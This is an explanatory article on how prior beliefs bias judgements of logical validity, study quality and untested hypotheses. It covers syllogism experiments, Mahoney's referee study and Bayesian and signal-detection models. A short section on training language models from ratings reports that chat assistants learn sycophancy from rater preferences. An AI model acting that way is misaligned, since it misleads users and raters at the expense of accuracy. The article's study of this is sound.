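# How Evaluators' Prior Beliefs Affect Their Judgement of Hypotheses, and What Idea Generators Learn from It

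## How prior beliefs can enter the judgement of arguments, studies and hypotheses

People who judge an argument, a scientific study or a new idea usually already have an opinion on its subject. A person's prior belief in a claim is how probable they thought it was before seeing the argument or study. The congruence of a conclusion is the degree to which it agrees with the evaluator's prior beliefs, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how much congruence affects people's judgements. Developers now train language models on people's ratings, and some of these models propose research ideas, so whatever influences the raters can also influence the models.

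In an experiment published in 1979 by the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues, two students who both supported the death penalty each read a description of a study on whether it deters murder. The experimenters had invented both studies, which used the same method of comparing homicide rates across American states. One student, whose study found that the death penalty deters murder, praised the study for covering "a carefully selected group of states". The other, whose study found that it does not, complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) quotes both remarks.

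MacCoun points out that a disagreement between two judges, such as these students, does not show which one is right, and both may be wrong. To call either judgement biased, an observer needs a standard for which considerations should count. Experimenters can then change one consideration (here the result), hold everything else fixed, and check whether the judgement changes when, by that standard, it should not. The standard depends on whether the evaluator is judging the validity of an argument, the quality of a study, or the promise of an untested hypothesis.

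### Whether an argument is valid

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. "All metals float on water; gold is a metal; therefore gold floats on water" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "All metals conduct electricity; copper conducts electricity; therefore copper is a metal" is invalid, although every statement in it is true. If salt water replaces copper, the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false, which cannot happen with a valid form.

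Knowing about gold or copper does not help answer either question. Congruence is irrelevant to validity, so an evaluator who gives it any weight has made a mistake. The usual form of this mistake is belief bias, the tendency to call an argument logically valid because its conclusion is believable.

Someone who rejects the conclusion about gold can legitimately doubt a premise, but the argument is still valid. In ordinary debate, "a bad argument" can mean an invalid one or one with a false premise. Experimenters can separate the two with formal puzzles by telling people to take the premises as true.

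### Whether a study is well made

Similarly, the quality of a study seems not to depend on its results. If the researchers chose sensibly which states to compare, their choice was sensible whatever the homicide rates turned out to be. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, called the tendency to rate a study's quality higher when its result agrees with one's prior belief the "agreement effect". An experimenter can test for it by holding the methods constant and varying the results, as Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, did with the manuscripts he sent to journal reviewers.

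It is harder to settle whether the agreement effect is an error than whether belief bias is. No reader sees everything that happened in a study. A report will not mention a spreadsheet column that someone mislabelled, so the reader has to estimate how reliable the work is, and a strange result is a clue that something may have gone wrong. An adult whose bathroom scale shows 20 kilograms concludes that the scale is broken without opening it. The psychologist Keith Stanovich defended this kind of inference in *The Bias that Divides Us* (2020), an essay for general readers in Quillette. He argued that scientists compare the data they expected with the data they got, and that the larger the gap, the more they question the source and the less weight they give it.

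He added the condition that the prior belief must come from evidence, not from a conviction that a person holds because they want it to be true. His example is a professor of psychology who knows the evidence that intelligence is substantially heritable but wishes that its heritability were zero. The professor uses a prior belief properly by reading a new study with the expectation of some heritability, but not by expecting none, because that expectation comes from the wish.

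Whether a surprising result should lower a study's rated quality therefore depends largely on what "quality" covers. A surprising result can lower one's trust in a finding, because the surprise may come from a fault that the report does not show. But when the description explains how the researchers chose their states, the result has no bearing on whether they chose well. The two students were commenting on the choice of states, so their remarks are hard to defend on Stanovich's grounds.

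A reader can also rate unwelcome studies lower while penalizing the same fault equally in every study. Disconfirmation bias, a term MacCoun takes from the psychologists Kari Edwards and Edward Smith, means searching harder for faults in arguments or evidence that contradict one's beliefs. Every fault the reader finds may be real, but the judgement is unfair because the reader finds fewer faults in a welcome study that has just as many.

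### Confirmation bias and myside bias

Belief bias and the agreement effect each concern one kind of judgement. Two other terms are much broader, and writers use them inconsistently.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) defined the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs, expectations or "a hypothesis in hand". He meant something people do unwittingly, unlike a defence lawyer who deliberately presents only one side. He also stressed that people can show this bias without caring about the answer. For example, suppose someone must discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other triplets and being told whether each fits. If they suspect "successive even numbers" and propose only triplets of that kind, but the real rule is "any three numbers in ascending order", they will hear "yes" every time and never discover their mistake,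 even though they have no stake in the guess.

*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) uses "myside bias" for evaluating evidence, generating evidence and testing hypotheses in a manner biased toward one's own prior opinions and attitudes. A supporter of the death penalty who can think of six reasons for it and one against shows myside bias even before evaluating any study. Nickerson treated this one-sided production of reasons as a form of confirmation bias. In *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, Baccini and Hartmann (2022) prefer to use "confirmation bias" for the testing of hypotheses and "myside bias" for the influence of prior beliefs on argument.

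The two cases call for different first remedies. The person with the number puzzle needs a better way of choosing tests, whereas the supporter of the death penalty may already know how to look for counterarguments but not do it.

### Bayes' theorem

Probability theory has a rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence. In words, Bayes' theorem states that the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some data equals its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true and divided by how probable the data are overall:

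$$p(H \mid D) = p(H) \times \frac{p(D \mid H)}{p(D)}$$

Here H is the hypothesis, D is the data, and the bar means "given". The overall probability of the data, p(D), is the average of their probability if the hypothesis is true and their probability if it is false, weighted by how probable the evaluator thinks each case is. The relevant property of the data is how many times more probable they are if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, which Nickerson calls the likelihood ratio. Data that are equally probable either way have a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

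An episode from 1995 illustrates what the theorem permits. The CIA had contracted the American Institutes for Research, a private research organisation, to evaluate a government programme on "remote viewing", a supposed form of extrasensory perception. The review panel included the statistician Jessica Utts and the psychologist Ray Hyman. An editor's note printed with Utts's evaluation in a parapsychology journal describes her as a leading proponent of such research and Hyman as a leading critic. According to UC Davis' *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence*, the two agreed that the programme had produced statistically significant results. Utts concluded in *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning* (1995) that psychic functioning was "well established", but Hyman held that unexplained departures from chance were "a far cry from compelling evidence".

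Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that such results have an 80% probability if remote viewing is real and a 4% probability if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so an evaluator who initially gave remote viewing a 50% probability of being real should raise it to about 95%, and one who started at 1% should raise it to about 17%. Both have read the evidence in the same way and reasoned correctly. Evaluators may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. A critic who suspects a hidden flaw in the experiments may think above-chance scores are quite probable without any psychic ability, which lowers the ratio. Hyman's remark is compatible with either explanation.

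MacCoun calls the prior probability in Bayes' theorem "an open door to personal bias". The theorem works with any prior, and the updated judgement is defensible as long as the evaluator assesses the evidence soundly. The prior should enter the calculation only once, as p(H), and it is counted twice if it also distorts how the evaluator reads the evidence.

Baccini and Hartmann turned this double counting into a formula. They write the likelihood ratio the other way up, as x, the probability of an argument if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true, so that a smaller x means stronger support. A person with prior belief b perceives this value instead:

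$$x' = 2x \cdot \frac{(1-b)^{\gamma}}{b^{\gamma} + (1-b)^{\gamma}}$$

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how the distortion grows with the strength of the belief. Suppose γ = ½ and an argument has x = ½, meaning it is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A person who gives the claim a 50% probability perceives x correctly. A believer at 90% perceives x as ¼, so the argument looks twice as strong as it is. A doubter at 10% perceives x as ¾, so the argument raises their belief to only about 13%, when it should raise it to about 18%. The order of arguments also matters, unlike under the ordinary theorem, because the first argument changes the belief that affects how the person perceives the next.

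Baccini and Hartmann also argue that the distortion can be rational. How well a claim fits with a person's other beliefs is itself evidence about the claim, they say, and someone who updates on both the argument and this fit can, under certain conditions, reach the same result as the biased reader. But a person's background beliefs have normally already gone into the prior. They acknowledge this, and reply that they mean the fit in the light of the new argument. The defence works only to the extent that the argument reveals a fit that the prior had left out.

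### Whether an untested hypothesis is promising

An untested hypothesis has no data of its own, so an evaluator applying Bayes' theorem has only the prior probability, p(H), which must come from what they already believe. An engineer who rejects a proposal for a perpetual-motion machine relies entirely on prior belief and is right to do so. Evaluators should set their beliefs aside when judging whether an argument is valid, but doing the same with an untested hypothesis would leave them with almost nothing to judge by.

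Congruence is nevertheless only partly legitimate here, because "promising" does not mean "probable". A test of a hypothesis that everyone is 99% sure of will probably teach them little. An unlikely hypothesis may deserve a test if a great deal would follow from its being true. MacCoun gives a rule from decision theory that makes the trade-off explicit. A person should accept a claim when its probability exceeds

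$$p^{*} = \frac{u(FP)}{u(FN) + u(FP)}$$

where u(FP) is how much the person minds accepting something false and u(FN) how much they mind rejecting something true. MacCoun had verdicts on research findings in view, but the rule carries over to the choice of what to test. If passing over a true hypothesis seems nine times as bad as wasting effort on a false one, the threshold is 0.1, and an evaluator can sensibly back an idea that they think will probably fail. An evaluator who minds both errors equally needs a probability above 0.5. These two could agree completely about how likely the idea is and still give it opposite ratings.

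An evaluator may give a hypothesis a low rating for several reasons. They may know of good evidence against it or worry that testing it would waste effort. It may conflict with a conviction, like the professor's wish about heritability. It may also fall outside the paradigm, the theories, methods and questions that a research community takes for granted. In that case a whole panel may rate it low, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The rating alone doesn't show which reason applies. With a study, an experimenter can check for bias by swapping the results and seeing whether the scores change. An untested hypothesis has no results to swap, so the surest check on the evaluators is to test it.

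### Training a language model on ratings

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings in three steps. First, a model that can already write produces several answers to the same request, and human raters score them or pick the better of two. Second, the developers train another model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. When raters compare pairs, developers often have the reward model give each answer a number, and adjust the model until the gap between two numbers matches how often raters prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Third, the first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the human raters, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the first model from drifting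 too far from its starting point.

The reward model learns from the ratings, usually without any record of the reasons behind them. If raters tend to score agreeable answers higher, agreement also raises the predicted score. Researchers have found that chat assistants learn sycophancy in this way, saying what the user or rater agrees with at the expense of accuracy.

The same training can be applied to an idea generator, a language model that proposes research hypotheses. Some of what it learns from its raters' prior beliefs is useful, such as not proposing perpetual-motion machines. But the ratings also reflect the raters' convictions, their paradigm and their research taste, meaning their preferences about which ideas are worth pursuing, and the training procedure does not separate these from knowledge. A logician could correct the ratings of doubtful arguments, but nobody yet knows whether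 an untested hypothesis is true. It is therefore unclear how much of a rise in the generator's scores comes from hypotheses that are more likely to survive a test, and how much from hypotheses that its raters were already inclined to believe.

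## Syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions

Psychologists have measured the effect of prior beliefs most precisely on judgements of validity, where logic determines the right answer. They use syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises and a conclusion each relate two categories with a word such as "all", "some" or "no". A well-known example is "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore, all roses are flowers."

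Many people accept this argument as valid, although it has the same fault as the one about copper. The premises would still be true if roses were some other kind of thing that also has petals.

### The two-by-two design

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) devised the experiment that most later researchers have copied, and that some have since given to language models. They varied two things independently: whether the syllogism was valid, and whether its conclusion was believable. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, used syllogisms like these:

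| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No beers are krabbers. Some krabbers are drinks. Therefore, some drinks are not beers. | No drinks are krabbers. Some krabbers are beers. Therefore, some beers are not drinks. |
| Invalid | No drinks are krabbers. Some krabbers are beers. Therefore, some drinks are not beers. | No beers are krabbers. Some krabbers are drinks. Therefore, some beers are not drinks. |

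"Krabbers" is a nonsense word, which keeps participants from having opinions about the premises. The experimenters also tell them to take the premises as true.

In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted these shares of the arguments as valid:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% |
| Difference | 0 points | 38 points |

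On average, people accepted 69% of the valid arguments and 50% of the invalid ones. Belief had a larger effect, with people accepting 92% of arguments with believable conclusions and 27% of those with unbelievable ones. The two effects interacted, as validity raised acceptance by 38 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable but made no difference when it was believable.

Few people have any stake in whether some drinks are not beers, so belief bias, like the mistake in the number puzzle, can arise even when people have no stake in the answer.

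### Explanations of the interaction

For decades psychologists concentrated on the interaction because it seemed to show that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve. Evans and colleagues suggested that people use selective scrutiny, meaning that they look at the conclusion first, accept it without much thought if it is believable, and work through the logic only if it is not. This explanation fits the two figures of 92% exactly, but it fits later results less well. In the first of two experiments by Stephens and colleagues, people accepted 83% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of the invalid ones, so they must have paid some attention to the logic even when they believed the conclusion.

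Response times also suggest that people notice the logic. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) reports that its 157 participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability pointed to different answers. If people judged only by whether the conclusion was believable, this conflict would not slow them down.

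Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, compare selective scrutiny with another explanation, misinterpreted necessity, in which people do not properly understand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. They reason first, and when they find that the premises allow the conclusion without forcing it, as with the roses, they decide by whether they believe it. If so, belief should matter only for invalid arguments. But in the 1983 experiment, people accepted 46% of valid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable and 92% when it was believable.

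A third explanation comes from the theory of mental models, in which people reason by imagining situations that fit the premises. Someone reading the first syllogism might imagine a garden in which the roses are among the flowers and everything has petals. The conclusion is true in that garden and is also believable, so the person stops there. If the conclusion were unbelievable, they would try to imagine a different situation in which the premises were true and the conclusion false.

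Evans and other colleagues later proposed selective processing, in which the believability of the conclusion directs the search from the start. People look for a situation that confirms a believable conclusion or refutes an unbelievable one. No situation can refute a valid argument, so belief should make little difference to how people judge valid arguments. An invalid argument can be refuted, and people are more likely to find the refutation when the conclusion is unbelievable, because they are looking for one. This is close to disconfirmation bias, but it affects how people judge logic instead of evidence.

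These accounts differ about when belief influences reasoning, but according to all of them, people tell valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion is unbelievable, so belief affects discriminability. The evidence for this was the interaction between validity and believability, which researchers calculated by subtracting one acceptance rate from another.

### How response bias can produce the same interaction

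Subtraction is a fair measure of discriminability only if a greater readiness to say "valid" raises the acceptance of valid and invalid arguments by the same number of points. Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, replaced it with a model in which people either detect an argument's status or guess. Suppose people recognise a valid argument with probability D<sub>v</sub> and an invalid one with probability D<sub>i</sub>, and otherwise guess "valid" with probability g. Then they accept a share D<sub>v</sub> + (1 − D<sub>v</sub>)g of the valid arguments and (1 − D<sub>i</sub>)g of the invalid ones, and the difference is

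$$D_v + g\,(D_i - D_v)$$

Unless D<sub>v</sub> and D<sub>i</sub> are equal, this difference depends on g, which has nothing to do with reasoning. If people recognise half of the valid arguments and a fifth of the invalid ones, the difference is 23 points when they guess "valid" for 90% of the rest and 44 points when they guess "valid" for 20%.

Klauer and colleagues applied their model to 22 earlier studies and found the data too sparse to decide between the explanations. They then ran new experiments and concluded from them that beliefs affect both people's reasoning and their readiness to say "valid" (recounted in Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014, *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*).

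Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) went further, with a model from signal detection theory, which psychologists had long used to study perception and memory. In this model every argument strikes a person as having some strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but strengths vary, so the valid and the invalid arguments form two overlapping bell curves. The person says "valid" whenever the strength is above a threshold. Discriminability is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and response bias is the position of the threshold. If the curves are equally wide, the distance in standard deviations is

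$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where H is the share of valid arguments that the person accepts and F the share of invalid ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose discriminability is 1 for both kinds of conclusion, with invalid arguments centred on 0 and valid ones on 1. Suppose also that the person uses a lenient threshold of −0.64 for believable conclusions and a stricter one of 0.5 for unbelievable ones.

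| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Valid arguments accepted | .95 | .69 |
| Invalid arguments accepted | .74 | .31 |
| Difference | .21 | .38 |
| d′ | 1.64 − 0.64 = 1 | 0.50 − (−0.50) = 1 |

This person reasons equally well about believable and unbelievable conclusions, but subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones makes them appear to reason nearly twice as well about unbelievable conclusions. Lowering the threshold adds 43 points to the acceptance rate for invalid arguments but only 26 to the rate for valid ones, because the rate for valid arguments is already close to its ceiling. Collecting more data would only make the mistaken inference look more certain.

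The example shows that response bias can create an interaction, but not that it created the one found in 1983. In the first experiment of that study, participants accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which gives a d′ of 0. With unbelievable conclusions, they accepted 46% of valid and 8% of invalid arguments, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. On this formula, a shift in threshold alone would leave d′ unchanged, so it cannot account for these rates.

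### Testing the threshold explanation

To test their model, Dube and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. Confidence ratings show how one person would respond at several thresholds. The strictest threshold counts only "valid, very sure" as acceptance, and the most lenient counts everything except "invalid, very sure". Plotting the acceptance rate for valid arguments against the rate for invalid ones at each threshold gives a curve called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Two conditions with equal discriminability should have points on the same curve. In their data, believable and unbelievable conclusions shared one curve, with the believable ones further toward the lenient end. They concluded that belief bias is simply a response bias.

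Klauer and Kellen (2011) disagreed, arguing that the line is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most studies. They also fitted a revised detect-or-guess model to Dube and colleagues' data. It fitted somewhat better than the signal detection model, and in it beliefs affected reasoning as well as response bias. Dube and colleagues replied with simulations in which the revised model fitted better only because it was flexible enough to fit more patterns, including accidental ones.

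Both sides had mostly analysed group totals, which can mislead. For example, two people may each have a d′ of 1, though one is cautious (accepting 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments) and the other lenient (accepting 84% and 50%). Their average acceptance rates, about 57% and 28%, give a d′ of only 0.76. If people's thresholds differ more for one kind of conclusion than for the other, averaging can create a false difference in discriminability or hide a real one.

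A 2018 meta-analysis avoided this by modelling each person and each form of syllogism separately. It used the original answers of 993 people from 22 studies that collected confidence ratings. Discriminability was almost identical for believable and unbelievable conclusions. After the data were taken into account, a difference of practically zero was about seven times as probable as before. The valid and invalid curves were also about equally wide, so the simple formula for d′ is usually good enough. These results strongly support Dube and colleagues, at least for the average participant, but 21 of the 22 studies took their syllogisms from the same 16 of the 512 possible forms.

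### A lower threshold or a stronger impression

Klauer and Kellen pointed out that equal discriminability is also consistent with a fixed threshold, because believable arguments, valid and invalid alike, might seem stronger. In the worked example, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gives the same four acceptance rates if both bell curves for believable conclusions move up by 1.14. This argument strength account has some support from research on memory, where people often fail to change their threshold from one item to the next. If people did lower their threshold for believable conclusions, they would have to change it constantly in a typical belief-bias experiment, because believable and unbelievable conclusions come in random order.

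Stephens and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving each person only one kind of conclusion. One group of 40 students judged 32 syllogisms with believable conclusions, and another group of 39 judged 32 with unbelievable ones. The researchers reasoned that if believable arguments merely seem stronger, each group should adjust its threshold to the arguments in front of it, and the groups should accept equal shares. But the belief bias was still there:

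| | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, believable | 83% | 56% |
| Same people, unbelievable | 71% | 37% |
| Separate groups, believable | 82% | 58% |
| Separate groups, unbelievable | 75% | 34% |

Their model had a further step for confidence, since people first answered and then rated how sure they were. In both experiments, the model fitted much worse when the threshold had to be the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions, but no worse when discriminability had to be the same. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, also concluded from the same pair of designs that people need less evidence to call a syllogism valid when they believe its conclusion.

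There are two reasons for caution. First, the prediction for separate groups depends on people setting their threshold by the arguments they see. All the participants had first practised on four abstract problems, and if they based their idea of a strong argument on those, or on life in general, the group with believable conclusions would accept more on the argument strength account too. Second, applying the simple formula to the group totals gives similar values of d′ when the same people judged both kinds (0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.89 for unbelievable ones), but 0.71 and 1.09 for the separate groups. The finding of equal discriminability in the second experiment therefore depends heavily on the more elaborate model.

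### What the explanations imply for evaluators

If beliefs only move the threshold, evaluators check the arguments they agree with as carefully as the rest but accept more of the invalid ones. Someone using their verdicts can correct for this fairly easily by comparing believable arguments only with each other, or by asking evaluators which of two arguments is better, so that a general readiness to say "valid" no longer matters. The person in the worked example would pick the valid argument from a pair 76% of the time, whether both conclusions were believable or both unbelievable.

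If arguments with believable conclusions seem stronger, comparing two arguments is a reliable way to find the valid one only when their conclusions are equally believable. If the valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion and the invalid one a believable conclusion, the invalid one would seem slightly stronger on average (1.14 against 1), and the same person would pick the valid one only 46% of the time.

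The problem is worse if beliefs reduce discriminability. An evaluator who hasn't looked for the flaw in an argument doesn't know it is there, so their verdict contains less information, and adjusting the scores can't restore what is missing. The remedy is to get evaluators to check arguments properly before they score them.

Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, used pairs for this reason. In their first two experiments, people saw two syllogisms side by side and chose the valid one, and there was no sign of belief bias. In the third, people could view only one set of premises at a time, and they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones, which a threshold cannot explain. The effect appeared again in two more experiments, where it depended on people's cognitive ability and on how inclined they were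 to think analytically. A side-by-side comparison therefore seems to do more than cancel out response bias, perhaps because having both sets of premises in view encourages people to compare the arguments directly and pay less attention to the conclusions.

Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, the other conditions under which accuracy suffered were higher cognitive ability and unlimited time to decide. Abler people with more time show the effect because checking less carefully only lowers accuracy for someone who could have checked well.

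Trippas and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave 76 psychology students 64 syllogisms each and a short test of abstract reasoning. Half of the students read the syllogisms in a pale, script-like font, because earlier researchers had reported that hard-to-read text makes people reason more carefully, but the font made these students less accurate. Among those who read the normal font, the more able students had a discriminability of 1.00 for believable conclusions and 1.48 for unbelievable ones, and the less able students had 0.56 and 0.60. Across both fonts, the less able students shifted their threshold by about 1.06 between the two kinds of conclusion, compared with 0.42 for the more able. The normal-font groups had only roughly twenty students each, so the exact values are uncertain.

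The 2018 meta-analysis reports much the same result in its largest study with data on individual thinking styles. The 182 participants were divided by their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. One asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 in 100 days; the tempting answer is 5 days and the correct one is 100. The 111 people who solved at least one puzzle had a d′ of 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones. The 71 who solved none had 0.55 and 0.49.

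A group average can therefore show no effect on discriminability even though some members check believable conclusions less well. Choosing better reasoners as evaluators also does not remove the influence of their beliefs. They are more accurate overall and their thresholds move less, but their own judgement is least accurate on arguments they already agree with.

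## Journal referees given the same study with opposite results

No rule settles whether a study is well made in the way that logic settles whether a syllogism is valid. Mahoney tested whether a study's results affect opinions of its quality by sending reviewers for a behaviourist journal versions of the same study with opposite results.

Behaviourist psychologists recommended rewards, such as prizes for children's schoolwork, to encourage useful behaviour. In the early 1970s other psychologists argued that this could backfire, because a child who wins prizes for an activity may come to value it less for its own sake and lose interest when the prizes stop. According to Mahoney, behaviourists denied this energetically and almost uniformly.

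### Five versions of one study

Mahoney picked 75 of the 1974 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods, and assumed that they held the behaviourist view. He invited them to referee a short article, supposedly for a book on behaviour modification, and 67 sent back reviews. Many worked hard on them, including one who wrote almost 2,000 words and another who did a statistical analysis by hand on data Mahoney had made up.

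The article described an experiment with three groups of preschool children, who could play with puzzles and books during two weeks of observation. For the next four weeks, one group won toy prizes for solving more puzzles, a second could keep playing but won nothing, and a third had no access to the puzzles and books. Six weeks later, all the children could play again for four weeks, without prizes. If prizes undermine interest, the children who had won them should now do worse than those who had only played. To reverse the result, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of these two groups.

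Mahoney randomly assigned the referees to five versions, all with the same introduction and methods. Two versions had clear results, one favourable to rewards and one unfavourable. A third stopped after the methods, and he told its referees that the remaining sections were still being prepared. The last two had ambiguous results, because one curve was higher but falling. The discussion section argued that rewards had done no harm in one of these versions and that they had done harm in the other. The referees used four-step scales, which he scored 0, 2, 4 and 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant "reject", 2 "accept with major revisions", 4 "accept with minor revisions" and 6 "accept".

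| Version | Reviews | Methods | Presentation of data | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for rewards | 12 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Results against rewards | 14 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | – | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous results, discussion for rewards | 13 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous results, discussion against rewards | 14 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

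Referees who saw results against rewards rated the methods 1.8 points lower than referees who saw results in favour of rewards, although the methods section was identical. One referee called the favourable version "an excellent paper", while a referee of the unfavourable one found "so many problems with this paper, it is difficult to decide where to begin". All five groups rated the topic's relevance at about 5, so the referees of the unfavourable version were not harsher about everything.

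Among referees of the two versions with clear results, ratings of the methods and final recommendations correlated at 0.94. Mahoney suspected a halo effect, in which a referee forms one impression of the paper and scores every part to match. If he was right, a separate score for methods adds very little information beyond the overall verdict.

The referees who saw no results recommended the paper about as warmly (3.4) as those who saw results in favour of rewards (3.2). On this measure, an unwelcome result lowered the rating considerably, but a welcome one did not raise it. For methods, however, the rating without results (3.4) fell between the ratings from referees who saw results for and against rewards. The referees who saw no results may have imagined the missing sections favourably, as some qualified their praise with phrases such as "assuming that the Discussion is reasonable".

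### The mistake that Mahoney had not planned

Mahoney had overlooked a typing error in the manuscript. The methods section described randomly dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Some referees also received a results section, which had a table with data for twelve children.

Three of the 12 referees who saw results in favor of rewards pointed out the mistake (25%), compared with 10 of the 14 who saw results against rewards (71%). Five of the 14 who saw no results, and so could detect it only from the impossible division, also pointed it out (36%).

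Disconfirmation bias would make referees more likely to notice a mistake when a study's results contradict their beliefs. An editor who received one review of each version would conclude that the paper with the unwelcome results was careless and the other was clean, though both contained the same mistake.

These figures call for caution because they rest on very few people. If one more referee of the favourable version had mentioned the mistake, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The ambiguous versions also showed the opposite pattern, with 7 of 13 referees pointing out the mistake when the discussion supported rewards and 4 of 14 when it argued against them. In addition, Mahoney could count only the referees who mentioned the mistake. Others may have noticed it and thought it too trivial to report, and a referee who intends to reject a paper has more reason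 to report such a mistake than one who intends to accept it.

### How strong the evidence is

The difference in methods ratings matters most for the agreement effect, but it is one of the less secure findings. An overall test across the five groups found no significant difference in methods ratings (F = 1.35, with about 2.5 needed for significance). Mahoney had planned the comparison between the two clear versions in advance, so he could reasonably test it separately, and the difference was just significant (t = 2.06). His means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the 1.8-point difference that runs from almost 0 to about 3.6, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to more than half the length of the scale.

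The referees also agreed very little with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance, their agreement was 0.03 on methods and 0.30 on the final recommendation. When Mahoney later asked them to predict these figures, they guessed about 0.7 for both. Random assignment keeps the disagreement from systematically favouring either version, but in groups of 12 and 14, a few severe referees landing in the same group by chance can create a sizeable gap.

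Mahoney inferred the referees' beliefs about rewards from their connection with the journal and never asked them directly. If some of them accepted that rewards can undermine interest, his comparison probably understates the effect of congruence on the others. The referees may also have known of earlier research that gave them reason to doubt the unfavourable result. Koehler later had a firmer basis for comparing opposing views, because he recruited parapsychologists and sceptics, who openly disagree about extrasensory perception.

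### Time spent on unwelcome arguments

Mahoney saw only the finished reviews, so he could not tell how hard each referee had looked for faults. Edwards and Smith, in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), measured this effort more directly in students judging everyday arguments.

They first asked 112 students for their opinions on 45 statements and chose seven issues that divided them, including the death penalty, hitting children and abortion. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students read two short arguments on each issue, one for each side. The argument for abolishing the death penalty, for instance, had the single premise that courts might sentence innocent people to death. The students rated how well each conclusion followed from its premise, under instructions to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion. A computer recorded their reading times.

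Edwards and Smith proposed that reading an argument automatically brings one's own beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with them, the person deliberately searches memory for material to undermine it, which takes time. If the argument fits them, the person more or less accepts it. A simpler explanation is that people remember more points in favour of their own side. If so, they should think of about as much material whether or not they agree with an argument.

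On five of the seven issues, students with firm opinions spent significantly longer reading the arguments they disagreed with and rated them about half as strong as the ones they agreed with. Neither difference was significant for the other two issues, death sentences for murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. The students had said they knew relatively little about these two and did not feel especially strongly about them.

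The students then had three minutes per issue to write their thoughts about one of the two conclusions. On the same five issues, they wrote more refutations when they opposed the conclusion than when they supported it. This is weaker evidence than the reading times, because the page showed only the conclusion, and anyone asked to comment on a position they reject will naturally write objections. The reading times could instead reflect familiarity, since people read familiar arguments faster and have mostly heard the arguments for their own side. Edwards and Smith tried to choose arguments that everyone would know, but they did not measure how familiar each was.

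In a second experiment they gave 85 students one argument against the death penalty. They chose students with similar scores on a test of facts about the topic, so that differences in knowledge could not explain the result. Students who disagreed with the argument wrote down 5.2 thoughts on average, compared with 3.5 for those who agreed. Those who disagreed produced about four refutations each, and those who agreed produced about one.

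Among students who disagreed with the argument, those with strong feelings about the death penalty wrote more refutations than those with equally extreme opinions but weaker feelings. They also repeated themselves more, rewording the same objection even though the instructions asked for distinct points. A long list of objections from a passionate critic may therefore contain fewer separate faults than it seems to. Edwards and Smith argue that it can be rational to spend extra effort scrutinising an improbable conclusion, but they do not defend counting one objection twice.

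### Agreement with the referee or simply a positive result

Referees may also prefer studies that find an effect to studies that find none, whatever they believed beforehand. Mahoney called his two clear versions "positive" and "negative", but both reported a difference between the rewarded children and the others, so this preference cannot explain why referees rated them differently. But it may help explain why the ambiguous versions, even those whose discussion took the behaviourist side, received lower recommendations than the version with clear results against rewards.

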